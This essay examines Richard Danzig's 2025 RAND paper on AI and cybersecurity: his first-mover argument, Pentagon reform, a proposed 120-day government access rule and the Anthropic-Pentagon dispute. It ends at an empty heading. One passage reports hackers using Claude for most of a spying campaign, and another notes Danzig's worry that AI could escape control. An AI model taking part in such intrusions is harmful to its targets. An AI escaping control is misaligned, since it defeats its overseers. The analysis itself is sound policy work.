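# Richard Danzig on artificial intelligence and the urgency of cybersecurity

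## Who Richard Danzig is and what the 2025 paper set out to do

Richard Danzig is an American lawyer and defense adviser who served as Secretary of the Navy under President Bill Clinton. On July 14, 2025, the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute that does much of its work for the US government, published his paper *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*. Danzig argues that artificial intelligence (AI) is automating both breaking into computer systems and protecting them, that whoever uses it first gains a large but brief advantage, and that the US government is too slow to be first. The paper's subtitle, "The Fierce Urgency of Now", is a phrase from Martin Luther King's 1963 speech at the March on Washington.

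### Career and earlier papers

Danzig came to AI after decades of watching the Pentagon plan, buy and delay. According to the encyclopedia entry *Richard Danzig*, he was Under Secretary of the Navy, the department's second-ranking civilian, from November 1993 to May 1997, and became the 71st Secretary of the Navy on November 16, 1998. In recent years he has mainly advised the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. MIT Seminar XXI's *Richard Danzig Session Overview* also lists him as a former member of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board and the Defense Policy Board, and a current trustee of RAND. RAND was therefore publishing one of its own trustees, in Expert Insights, a series for individual specialists' views on current policy questions. The paper makes more sense as an insider's considered opinion than as the result of a RAND study.

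A dispute in the 1990s explains much of Danzig's impatience. As Under Secretary, he pressed the Joint Staff, the officers who work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to take biological warfare seriously and, among other things, vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some of the officers preferred to wait for a vaccine that would work against every biological threat. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who sided with Danzig, told them that such a vaccine was a fantasy. Danzig retold the story in July 2025 in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview with the podcast's host, Jordan Schneider, and Teddy Collins, a former White House official who had helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. Danzig sees the same habit in officials who put off using the AI they have because a far more capable system is supposedly coming.

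Danzig's distrust of confident forecasts is older than his interest in AI. In *Driving in the Dark*, Danzig (2011) pointed out that the Department of Defense chooses its major weapons by predicting future threats. Because such predictions often fail, he wanted the department to prepare for being wrong and to buy things it could adapt. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank whose board he then chaired, published the paper on October 26, 2011. Time's *Pentagon’s Poorly-Performing Prediction Predilection* highlighted one of the paper's ten propositions, that the tendency to predict is especially deeply embedded in the department.

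He turned to computers in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, which CNAS released on July 21, 2014, with nine recommendations for coping with insecure information technology. The title refers to the technology, which both helps and harms its users. For example, an organization that gathers its data in one place works faster, but a thief who gets in can take all of it. Danzig did not expect to make the systems safe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, the report's first goal was to keep the insecurity from growing so bad that the country could not, or dared not, act on a fundamental security decision. At the launch, according to Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he blamed technologists' ignorance of how people will use what they build and policymakers' ignorance of how much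 it has changed their work.

Four years later, on May 30, 2018, CNAS published *Technology Roulette*, in which Danzig warned that militaries racing for technological superiority would lose control of some of what they made. That warning is in some tension with the 2025 paper's call for speed.

Danzig drew much of the thinking in the fifth paper from the fourth. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Danzig (2022) objects to the usual practice of comparing AI with a single human mind. He argues that people invented bureaucracies and markets, like thinking machines, to process more information than one person can. All three reduce reality to something narrow (an entry on a form, a price, a string of bits) and then look for patterns in what is left, so they miss context. *The Third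 Artificial Intelligence*, an Asimov's Addendum essay that grew out of a dinner with Danzig, quotes him describing all three as "remarkably smart and remarkably stupid, remarkably powerful and remarkably vulnerable."

Engineers usually test a machine once and then certify it. Danzig thinks a machine that keeps learning should be managed like a junior official, with probation, supervision, audits, wider duties if its work is good and removal if it is not.

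In 2025 Danzig reversed his earlier comparison and used AI to explain bureaucracies. He told ChinaTalk that bureaucracies, like AI models, have weights. In a model, these are the numbers that determine how much each piece of information counts toward the output. The Army exists for land warfare and the Navy for war at sea, so land and sea count heavily when the Pentagon divides up money and promotions. Cyber has no service of its own, so it counts for less than it should, however good the case for it. Danzig describes weights as programmed in, which is not quite right for AI, because models develop them through training on examples. But armed services also develop their habits that way, so the analogy still holds and is arguably stronger with this correction.

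### From flaw to fix

The 2025 paper uses a few terms that an imaginary example can explain. A hospital lets patients book appointments on a web page. The program behind the page sets aside memory for a 64-character name, but the programmer forgot to make it check the length. A longer name spills into the adjacent memory, and a carefully written one can carry instructions that the computer then runs. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. The carefully written name is an exploit, which is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause some effect.

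Suppose an honest researcher finds the flaw and tells the company that sells the program. The company writes and publishes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here it might be a single line that rejects long names. The hospital remains exposed until the patch is running on its own machine. Somebody there has to hear about the patch, check that it does not disrupt the billing system, and restart the machine when nobody needs it, which can take weeks. Meanwhile, an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which line changed, which helps reveal the flaw.

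If a criminal had found the flaw first, users would have had no patch to install, because nobody able to write one would have known it was needed.

AI can speed up the search for flaws for both attackers and defenders. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares the problem with medicine, where doctors cannot learn to treat poisonings without also learning how to poison. A model that can read code, find a vulnerability and repair it also has the knowledge an attacker needs. Whether attackers or defenders gain more is known as the question of the offense-defense balance, and the field lacks good ways to answer it. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), an expert consultation on AI's uses in attack and defense, begins by acknowledging that cybersecurity currently has no reliable metrics. Danzig's argument does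 not depend on the answer, because he claims that going first brings an advantage in either case.

Three US government bodies come up repeatedly in this debate. The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and other electronic intelligence, and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Cyber Command is the military command for computer network operations. It borrows much of its staff from the NSA and the armed services for two or three years at a time, an arrangement Danzig thinks does not work. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, helps other civilian agencies and the operators of services such as power grids and hospitals defend themselves, but neither it nor the other two can install a patch on the imaginary hospital's computer.

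### A case study with ten propositions

Danzig wrote the paper for two audiences. He warns national security decisionmakers that they cannot do their jobs unless they prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity, and he describes the government's current failings, their consequences, and his proposed remedies. For readers interested in how technologies and human decisions shape one another, he treats cybersecurity as a case study and draws ten propositions from it, the same number as in *Driving in the Dark*. The paper is about 70 pages long, and roughly the first ten describe what AI might soon make possible in attacking and defending software. In the last lines, he argues that the Department of Defense has heard the alarm about AI and now has to act on it.

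Danzig gave ChinaTalk two reasons for focusing on cybersecurity. It matters in itself because so much else runs on software, and it is representative, in that what happens there suggests what will happen elsewhere as institutions take up AI. He calls this process assimilation, meaning that an organization absorbs a technology into its people, procedures and decisions. Danzig wants to keep both the technology and the organization in view, since each changes in response to the other. Technologists tend to focus on the technology, and officials on the organization.

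The first reason is hard to dispute. The second is weaker, partly because Danzig himself holds that AI is "spiky", a term he credits to Dave Aitel of OpenAI, meaning that it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others. If so, the pace of progress on one task is a poor guide to the pace on another. Software also suits AI unusually well because it is already text, a computer can often check at once whether an attack or a repair works, and copies cost almost nothing. Lessons about slow promotion boards and misweighted budgets may well carry over from cyber to fields such as logistics or medicine, but lessons about speed may not.

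### The New World comparison

Danzig explains why he kept to one small area by comparing governments' view of AI today with European governments' view of the Americas in about 1500. Those governments, he told ChinaTalk, knew that the discovery was important, that it would change things and that they had to be involved, but their beliefs about the place were largely fantasy. They believed in a Northwest Passage and a Fountain of Youth, and they thought the inhabitants came from India. An accurate chart of one stretch of coast would help a ruler in that position more than another theory of the whole continent, and Danzig offers his account of cybersecurity as that kind of chart.

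Danzig's comparison of AI to the New World extends beyond ignorance. The European powers brought their rivalries and smallpox across the ocean, and he likens the smallpox to the malevolence that people bring to AI. The New World changed Europe in turn. Private companies also did much of the exploring and ruling. His main example is the British East India Company, founded in 1600, whose army grew to twice the size of the British government's. He cites the historian William Dalrymple for the view that the company, not Britain, conquered India. Such companies made it harder for governments to read one another's intentions, and Danzig expects AI companies to have a similar effect.

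The columnist Ross Douthat later drew on a history of the conquistadors to make the same point in *AI is to future as new world was to 16th century Europe* (2026). He emphasizes how many possibilities were open in the early 1500s, when the Indies might have been an archipelago, a gateway to China, an unknown continent or a realm of myth.

The comparison fails in one respect, because the American coastline stayed the same while the mapmakers worked, whereas AI is changing as people study it. Danzig partly concedes this by offering a second analogy, the passage from feudalism to a market economy, which nobody in 1500 could have foreseen in any detail. He dates that change from 1500 to 1700 and thinks AI may bring changes of similar importance in under ten years. He says that no single metaphor captures AI, and he counts three or four of his own in the same conversation.

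### How Danzig wrote it

The paper took Danzig six months to write, and AI kept changing during that time. OpenAI released its model o3, which did well at mathematics and coding, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its models. Danzig told ChinaTalk that he kept going back to sentences saying AI "may be capable" of something to record that it had already done it. He would also write three pages on an idea, and then someone else would publish fifteen better ones. He changed his mind often, and says he began with some naive views.

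The day after Danzig declared the manuscript finished, he learned two things he wished he had known earlier. One concerned formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a program cannot misbehave in specified ways. His paper briefly describes a Pentagon research project that used formal methods to protect helicopters' software against a red team, testers who played the attackers. He had not realized that the experiment was already complete, and would have given it more space if he had.

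Toward one o'clock one morning, when Danzig had nearly finished writing, a colleague sent him a paper on the offense-defense balance in cybersecurity. Another colleague had obtained it by putting a research question to an AI model. Danzig had used AI for his own paper only for a little help with research. He thought the model's paper was worthwhile. It missed what he considered central, but his objections were the sort he might have to a reasonable colleague's work. He had spent six months on his paper, and the model had taken about six minutes. He thought his own was better, though "not in a different league", and he wondered whether the kind of work he did had become an anachronism.

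This is one author's reaction to one document late at night, so it provides very little evidence of what AI could do in mid-2025. Danzig recounts the episode mainly to describe how it affected him. He asks what it must be like to be 25 and thinking of starting such a project, if the episode could unsettle a former Navy Secretary with decades of practice. He worries most about the lost learning, because he writes to find out what he thinks, and a person who gets the finished paper from a machine in six minutes skips that process.

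## Why Danzig thinks the first side to use AI gains most

The paper that an AI model wrote in six minutes dealt with whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Danzig leaves that question open. What he considers fundamental, he told ChinaTalk, is a first-mover advantage that is "significant but perishable". His case for it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI automates the work of finding flaws in software, exploiting them and fixing them.
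2. Rivals soon have AI that is about as good, so any lead is short.
3. During a short lead, a side can patch its own systems, or place exploits in an opponent's, before the opponent is ready.
4. Some of what it does in that time keeps its value after the lead has gone.
5. Therefore whoever puts new AI to use first gains a large advantage, whether AI favors attackers or defenders in the end.

Danzig's argument depends on the gains from a lead outlasting the lead itself, though he does not spell this out. If a country that was three months ahead lost everything it had gained once its rival caught up, the lead would help it for only those three months.

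Danzig thinks the advantage goes to whoever uses AI first, even if someone else built it. If a company released a model to the whole world at once, he would still expect the side that adopted it fastest to come out well ahead, because that side could patch or attack before the others were ready. He finds it astonishing that the leading companies are American and yet Washington has not tied them more closely to national security. A country with the best laboratories can still lose the advantage if its military takes a year to approve a model that a rival's hackers were using in the first week.

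### Short leads

Danzig thinks people exaggerate the gaps between countries. He pointed to DeepSeek and Kimi, another Chinese model, as examples of how fast others follow. Later evidence supports him. According to IAPS's 2026 think-tank paper *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, OpenAI released a model that came close to Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmarks within weeks of Mythos's announcement, and estimates put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. But benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, not how many ministries have it working, so the gap in use could be much longer than the gap in scores, or the country with the lower-scoring models could be ahead in using them.

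Danzig says a short lead can still be critical if the side that is ahead knows how to use it. He also allows that a small lead could grow instead of shrinking if AI becomes good enough to improve AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He told ChinaTalk that he finds this possibility hard to weigh. It would make going first even more valuable, but the argument would be different because the advantage would no longer be perishable.

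### Why the long-run winner matters less

Specialists disagree about whether AI will favor attackers or defenders. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) warns that new developments may help attackers more than defenders, adding to the advantage attackers already have because they need to succeed only once. Maschmeyer argues in *Deception and Detection* (2025) that AI will favor defenders, because defending depends on recognizing patterns, which AI models do very well, while attacking takes creative deception, which he thinks they struggle with.

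Both could be right at different times. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that defenders will have the advantage in the long term, but that attackers will have a temporary opportunity first, because defenders are slow to adopt AI and much of their work has become compliance. If so, a navy or a hospital could not decide what to do this year just by knowing who wins eventually. That is a good reason to care about timing, even without relying on Danzig's authority.

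Danzig can argue that going first helps whether attackers or defenders win in the end, but the offense-defense balance still affects how much the lead is worth and how best to use it. If defenders win, a country that patches early becomes safe sooner than it otherwise would, and the benefit is protection during the dangerous months in between. If attackers win, early patching helps less, because they will keep finding other ways in.

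### Two ways to spend a lead

The defensive use is simpler. A side with better AI can find and patch flaws in its own software before anyone else finds them. Patches normally last, so those flaws are gone by the time rivals acquire the same ability. New code introduces new flaws, so the work has to continue.

The other use Danzig describes is to embed exploits in an opponent's systems in advance, to deter it from attacking. He wants to deter physical attacks as well as cyberattacks, since a government has a reason not to start a war if it suspects its power grid might fail on the first day.

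Using planted exploits to deter an opponent is a weaker use of a short lead, for reasons that go back to Danzig's earlier work. The opponent has to believe that the exploits are there, but any proof detailed enough to convince it may also help it find them. Exploits also lose their value over time. *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), a Breaking Defense article based on an interview with Danzig about *Technology Roulette*, explains that cyber weapons must be closely tailored to their targets, as Stuxnet was to Iran's nuclear equipment. Once the enemy starts patching the flaws that a weapon relies on, its owner must "use it or lose it". AI makes this worse, because a rival that catches up can use its own models to find and remove the exploits in its systems. The first-mover argument is therefore considerably stronger for defense than for deterrence, since a patch will usually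 outlast the lead that produced it and a planted exploit may not.

### Three stages of an attack

In mid-2025, AI could automate some stages of an attack more than others. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, Danzig separated reconnaissance, social engineering and exploitation, and judged exploitation the hardest for AI. A reader commenting on the ChinaTalk interview similarly wrote that Danzig was more cautious in the paper about exploitation than about reconnaissance.

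Reconnaissance means learning about the target. For the imaginary hospital from the previous section, that includes finding out which booking program it runs, which version, and who looks after it. Much of this is on public web pages and in job advertisements, so collecting it mostly means reading a lot of text. Social engineering means deceiving people into giving access. A model might write to the hospital's technician in the style of the software supplier and ask for a password. Exploitation means using the flaw, here by submitting the overlong name.

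The ranking probably reflects how much error each stage tolerates. A wrong guess about the hospital's software does the attacker little harm, and only one of a thousand deceptive messages has to fool a technician. But an exploit with one misplaced instruction usually just crashes the program. However, an attacker can test an exploit on a private copy and see at once whether it works, and AI developers need such quick, clear feedback to make models better at a task.

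Danzig's judgment was out of date within months. In *Scaling Intelligence*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen describes Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against roughly thirty targets, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Danzig had underestimated the pace, which supports both his case for haste and his warning about forecasts. An official who had planned around the paper's ranking would have needed a new plan after about four months.

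### How much work could the machines do?

The same summary gives a rough estimate by Danzig of what he calls automated intelligence, the amount of mental work that machines could supply. It starts from hours. A person with a 40-hour job works less than a quarter of the 168 hours in a week, and a machine can work all of them, or about 4 times as many. Danzig assumes that the machine is also 100 times as fast, so that one copy does the work of 400 people. He then supposes that somebody runs between 100,000 and 1 million copies:

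4 × 100 × 100,000 = 40 million

4 × 100 × 1,000,000 = 400 million

The result is 40 million to 400 million times what one person can do. Most of that multiple comes from the number of copies, and multiplying by that number makes sense only if the work divides neatly among the copies and every part of the work speeds up.

A hypothetical example, not Danzig's, shows how much depends on the second condition. Suppose repairing a flaw takes a person 100 hours. AI can speed up the 95 hours spent searching the code, writing the patch and testing it. In the other 5, someone at the hospital has to check that the patch won't disrupt the billing system, and nothing speeds that up. Even if AI does its part instantly, the repair still takes 5 hours, so it can be at most 20 times faster.

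Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI does 95% of a job *s* times faster, the whole job runs

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/*s*)

times faster. With Danzig's factor of 100 for speed, that comes to about 17. Raising the factor to a million brings it to just under 20.

More copies help when there are many flaws to repair, since a thousand copies can work on a thousand flaws at once. But if the 5% of each repair that can't be sped up is five hours of staff time, the staff can finish only 20 times as many repairs as before, and the rest of the machines' output waits in a queue. If those five hours are instead spent waiting, for example until the computer can be restarted at night, the copies can work on other repairs in the meantime and the total could rise much further.

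The Claude campaign allows a rough estimate of the speedup. If people did 10 to 20 percent of the work, measured in time, then each operation could have been at most five to ten times faster, even if the model did its share instantly. That would still be a large gain for a spy agency.

The slow part is probably larger for defenders. An attacker needs nobody's permission to restart the hospital's computer and does not care about the billing system. Aspen Digital observed that by 2026 the constraints were checking the findings, the capacity of software maintainers, and how fast organizations could absorb patches, rather than finding flaws. Danzig's enormous numbers may therefore be some guide to how fast the leading side could find flaws, but they are much less useful for judging how fast it could fix them.

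Running the copies also costs money. CNAS lists the growing cost of running the most capable models among the developments that could favor attackers. Danzig told ChinaTalk that using a trained model takes notably less computing power than creating one. That is true for a single copy, but running a million copies could still take a lot of computing power.

Danzig's first-mover argument does not depend on a figure as high as 400 million. A twentyfold gain would be a serious advantage if a rival lacked it for a few months. The estimate is better read as a reason to expect a large change than as a measure of its size.

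### "Spiky" progress and the wait for AGI

Running more copies of a model helps only with tasks the model can do, so a million copies of a model that cannot write a working exploit will produce none. The "spiky" progress that Danzig describes therefore matters to his argument about time, because it means there may be no single day on which AI becomes powerful. A military that waits for one will miss the advantages that arrive earlier, task by task.

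Many people have in mind the day when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI usually means a system that matches people at nearly all mental work. Danzig is skeptical of the concept, and of superintelligence, which would exceed people. He expects either to come unevenly. He also doesn't think it would come "like the coming of the Messiah" and sweep everything else away, because a model is one part of a larger system and much depends on how the other parts adapt to it. Likewise, he expects the contest in cyberspace to continue, with AI supplying new weapons.

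When asked for a historical parallel, Danzig offered nuclear weapons. Some people thought that a country with the bomb no longer needed such strong conventional forces, but they found that it still did, for the many conflicts too small for a nuclear threat. Officials are similarly tempted to see a future AGI as a trump card that excuses them from attending to the present.

Danzig also sees the opposite habit in the Pentagon, which puts today's needs, such as munitions for Ukraine, ahead of any technology. He respects those needs, but he says AI requires planning from month to month or year to year, while the Pentagon tends to think about either today or the distant future.

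Danzig's argument depends heavily on timing, even though he distrusts prediction and regards timing as the hardest thing to predict. His example is the stock market, where companies must disclose a great deal and still nobody has found a good way to time purchases. Investors get around the problem by holding shares for years, or by trading so often that no single moment matters much. Danzig's advice to the government resembles the long-term investor's approach. He thinks the government should build up expertise, working relations with the AI companies and the ability to absorb new tools now, because these will be useful whenever the larger changes come.

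### Collins's objection

ChinaTalk co-host Teddy Collins had more often seen a different failure while working at the White House. When he and his colleagues asked people in the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies about AI, many agreed that it would be a very big deal, but then named one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30% within 18 months. Collins thought these people could not see the less likely but transformative possibilities, and they worried him more than did officials who expected AGI to change everything. He asked whether his view conflicted with Danzig's advice.

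Danzig answered that timid plans were part of the same problem as postponed ones. Too few senior people know AI deeply, too many officers lack even a working knowledge of it, the companies and the government are too far apart, and the Pentagon neglects cyber as a field. Fixing these things would help with both. A little later he conceded that people generally ask how a new technology can help them do what they already do. He recalled that when IBM brought out its personal computer, his law firm thought it would be great for word processing. He sees the military doing the same when it proposes AI to assist a pilot or an analyst.

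Danzig's reply is fair but incomplete. People who wait for AGI and people who settle for a 30% improvement both underrate the AI they already have, and better-informed leaders would be less likely to make either mistake. But Collins had also asked how a department with limited time and staff should divide its effort between near-term automation and much stranger possibilities, and Danzig simply chose the present. An official told to use what exists now could easily propose exactly the project Collins complained about. Danzig is relying on experience with current tools to make people more ambitious. It may, but the law firm's early experience with computers could just as easily have improved only its word processing.

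### Does haste conflict with "Technology Roulette"?

In 2025 Danzig treats the quick spread of technology as a reason to hurry, but in 2018 he drew a very different lesson from it. According to CNAS's summary of *Technology Roulette*, a technology almost invariably spreads soon after it is invented. Danzig concluded then that dangerous systems would soon be in the hands of countries with lower safety standards and smaller safety budgets, and that more systems would interact in more unforeseen ways. He expected accidents to follow, and thought military superiority would not prevent them, because deterrence discourages malevolence but has no effect on mistakes. He also expected progress toward superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

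The two positions are compatible up to a point. Even in 2018 Danzig recognized strong reasons for the American military to seek superiority. He asked it to expect accidents, plan for the consequences and design systems that could recover from failure, but he did not ask it to stop. Early patching fits that advice well, because it closes holes through which anyone's runaway program could spread. A faulty automatic patch could disable machines that no attacker had touched, but testing and gradual installation can limit that risk.

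Planting exploits is much harder to reconcile with the earlier warning. In the 2025 interview, Danzig imagined a cyberattack arriving after his own side and some of its opponents had all developed AI systems for attack. He would not know whether it was deliberate, a malfunction, or something like an escape from a biology laboratory. Breaking Defense had described a similar case in 2018, in which an AI blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid. A human still decides whether to retaliate, but does so based on the AI's mistake.

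Danzig has little faith in that human being. In *Technology Roulette* he found that keeping people "in the loop" had a small and declining benefit. He made the same point to ChinaTalk with the example of a president who has 30 minutes to respond to a nuclear attack. Satellites detect the missiles and computer models interpret the signals, so machines may have largely shaped the decision before the president begins to think about it. A government that has planted exploits and fears losing them would be under even more pressure to act before it understood what was happening. Danzig's own example of such pressure is 1914, when complex mobilization plans gave an advantage to whoever moved first.

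Danzig still has this worry. He told ChinaTalk that technology and its users evolve together, and that AI could escape control on its own or because of how people respond to it. He also thinks competitors are probably good for humanity in the long term because they restrain the United States, though fear of them may drive governments to act badly. He puts less emphasis on remedies than he did in 2018, when he wanted reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties with America's opponents. In the interview, he asks how people would respond to an ambiguous attack but doesn't answer.

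*Technology Roulette* includes a checklist that can be used to judge the newer proposals. Jason Matheny, then director of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funding body, wrote it for use before starting a new program. He asked whether any first-mover advantage would last after a competitor followed, whether defenses could be developed before or alongside offensive capabilities, and how foreign intelligence might misinterpret the work. AI for patching does well on all three questions, although searching for flaws at home also reveals flaws in any software that an opponent uses too. Planted exploits do badly because a competitor that catches up can remove them, and a foreign service that finds one cannot reliably tell whether the Americans put it there to prevent a war or to start one.

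## What Danzig wants the US government to change, and what it has done

Danzig thinks the US government will be slow to use AI in cyberspace mainly because of the Pentagon's structure. No military service gives cyber the weight that the Army gives land warfare, so even a good argument for cyber funding starts at a disadvantage. Senior officers cannot correct this by themselves, he told ChinaTalk, because none of them can move money from one service to another.

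Some outside evidence supports these weights. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that has published two monographs arguing for a separate cyber service, held a press call on the subject in September 2025. According to the transcript, FDD's *Building the Future U.S. Cyber Force* (2025), the chiefs of the armed services agree that cyber is a priority but rank it around 11th to 13th out of 13 or 14. A program ranked that low usually loses money when another needs it. This is an advocate's account of what the chiefs say, not a survey, but it is what one would expect if Danzig were right.

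Danzig also has complaints about AI itself. He faults the Pentagon for buying it as a finished product and for neglecting expertise and data, according to the machine-written summary of his paper. A model bought that way can be out of date before its users finish their training, whereas a destroyer stays much the same for years after delivery. Collins raised a related problem in the interview, and Danzig largely agreed. Agencies used to commission a separate narrow system for each job, so each office could buy its own. Now that one large model does many jobs, offices that have never shared a budget have to pool their money.

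### A cyber service or a stronger Cyber Command

Danzig's model for reform is Special Operations Command, which directs commandos from all the services. He thinks it works because the services had already trained and promoted special operators, so the command could draw on people who had made a career of the work. Cyber Command has no such supply, because its borrowed staff soon return to their main careers. For many of its civilians, that means returning to the NSA, which trains and promotes them for intelligence work. Danzig admires the NSA but thinks it suffers from *déformation professionnelle*, the narrowing of a person's outlook by their profession. He wants people to be able to spend a whole career in cyber and reach senior rank.

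If Special Operations Command succeeded because the services supplied experienced people, as this explanation holds, giving Cyber Command similar powers will achieve little until the services supply experienced cyber specialists too. Congress has tried to make them do so. A speaker on FDD's call counted 50 to 60 pieces of legislation on cyber forces in eight or nine years, compared with about 15 in 20 years for special operations. Danzig describes Congress as a brake or an accelerator but not a steering wheel, and the small effect of so many laws suggests he is right.

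Since the paper appeared, most proposals have addressed the same weakness. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Pyburn and Weggeman (2025) wanted to strengthen Cyber Command. They thought outdated purchasing and fragmented recruitment were holding it back. Waterman (2025), in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command*, reported that the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had proposed a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps. A RAND study of the options, including a separate service, found that military leaders face hundreds of challenges in managing the cyber workforce, according to RAND's *Policy Currents* (2025).

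The Pentagon chose to reform the existing arrangement through its Cyber Force Generation Plan, also called CYBERCOM 2.0, which is meant to improve how the military produces cyber specialists. A subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) held a hearing on the plan in January. Supporters of a separate cyber service have meanwhile stopped arguing about whether to create one. On June 1, FDD (2026) presented a commission's report that deliberately left that question aside and described the service's mission and how to set up the service.

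A separate service would answer Danzig's complaint more fully, because it would have its own budget, its own promotions and a chief with a reason to fight for both. But it fits his timetable badly. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery, who spoke for FDD in June, excused Cyber Command's troubles in its first three to six years as those of a startup, and saw similar difficulties in the Space Force. Danzig wants the Pentagon to plan for AI from month to month, and a new service that needed even three years to settle down would come too late for many of the short leads that worry him.

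### Promotions and expertise

Danzig's quickest remedy needs no new organization, only a determined civilian leader working with open-minded officers. He thinks this is the nearest substitute for competition in business, where, he says, startups replace firms that do not adapt. A country does not create several navies and keep the best one. The civilian leader's strongest tool is influence over promotions. For three- and four-star posts, the secretary of a service recommends an officer to the secretary of defense, who recommends one to the president, who makes the nomination. Danzig would have these civilians pick officers who understand AI and ask them for a commitment to it before nominating them. Ambitious lower-ranking officers would then see that promotion depended on understanding AI and committing to it.

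Having secretaries ask generals for a commitment to AI is a plausible way to change a bureaucracy's priorities, and Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, knows how the process works. But it depends on good civilian leaders, because a secretary who can ask for that commitment can also ask for political loyalty. Danzig said in July 2025 that he was not seeing the civilian leadership he had in mind, and found this deeply troubling.

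The machine-written summary also lists nonprofit research centers among his remedies. These centers can pay specialists more than the civil service does and keep them for decades, which would help with the shortage of experts and the rotation problem. RAND, where Danzig is a trustee, runs several of them for the government.

### Partnership and the Anthropic dispute

Danzig wants the government to invest more in AI companies and exchange staff with them. In return, he wants the companies to give national security a prominent place when they decide what to release, how to build safeguards and where to direct research. He told ChinaTalk that the companies worry about biological attacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) but do not really focus on national security. He sees a precedent in the drug industry, which earns most of its money elsewhere but developed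 COVID vaccines when the government offered incentives.

Collins asked whether companies with ethical concerns could set conditions before working with the military. Danzig answered that this was a reason to collaborate, because a company that works closely with the Pentagon can ask for reassurance about one thing in exchange for help with another. Without that relationship, he said, a company cannot even see how the Pentagon uses its models.

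Anthropic's experience is a hard test of that answer. In July 2025, the month Danzig's paper came out, the company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon bar a supplier's products on security grounds.

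The department relied on two legal bases, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. In August a California judge called one designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

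Anthropic had bargained much as Danzig suggested, and it lost the Pentagon as a customer. A close partner has little of the leverage Danzig assumed when the government can punish it for refusing and buy elsewhere. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. The dispute also hurt the Pentagon, which gave up the models of a leading American developer.

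The appeals court's reasoning is close to another of Danzig's beliefs, that the state should not depend on private permission in matters of security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing functions the department considered necessary. Danzig wants companies to be able to bargain and the government to have the final say, but the dispute showed that bargaining can achieve little when both sides care enough about the outcome.

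### The case for 120 days

Danzig told ChinaTalk that if cooperation fails, the government will get what it needs through regulation, though he is "not a fan of that". According to the machine-written summary, the rule he has in mind would legally reserve a major model for government use for 120 days before its release. The law would in effect create the short lead his first-mover argument depends on.

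His deeper reason is that a government should have more capacity for violence than any citizen. He argues that nobody would accept a private army too big for the United States to control. He thinks a superintelligence would be at least as powerful as violence. Its owner could sway politics with disinformation or beat everyone else in the financial markets, even before using it militarily. He cannot imagine leaving such power to the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

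Danzig is skeptical of superintelligence and tells officials not to wait for it, which is a problem for this argument. A more modest version avoids that problem. If AI advances unevenly, a company could have an unmatched ability to break into software while its models remained ordinary at everything else, and the state would already have a reason to want that ability first. This supports early government access, but it doesn't show that the access should be exclusive or last four months.

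Three figures from 2026 suggest that 120 days is a very long time. The first is the pace of new models. IAPS dates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to February and Mythos Preview to two months later, and Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June. A developer that finishes a model every two months would have two newer ones by the time the first came out after 120 days, and one that finishes a model every seven weeks would also be well into a third.

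IAPS also cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, the US government's newest model would be about twice as capable as the public's under a 120-day rule, but only about 1.2 times as capable under a 30-day rule (2^(30/120) ≈ 1.19).

If Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones, a 120-day wait could also use up more than half of the longest estimated lead and all of the shortest. With the shortest lead, Chinese hackers could be using a comparable model a month before American companies could use the American one. This may slightly overstate the risk, because rivals learn from released models and a delay would slow them too.

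The 120-day period would also help only if the government could use it. A department that took four months to approve a model would finish just as everyone else got it. The government also could not do the defensive work alone. If the NSA found the flaw in the imaginary hospital's booking program, it could tell the supplier, who would write a patch, or it could keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on foreign hospitals that run the same program. Exclusive access makes keeping quiet more tempting, because nobody outside the government has the tool that would reveal the flaw.

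### Executive Order 14409
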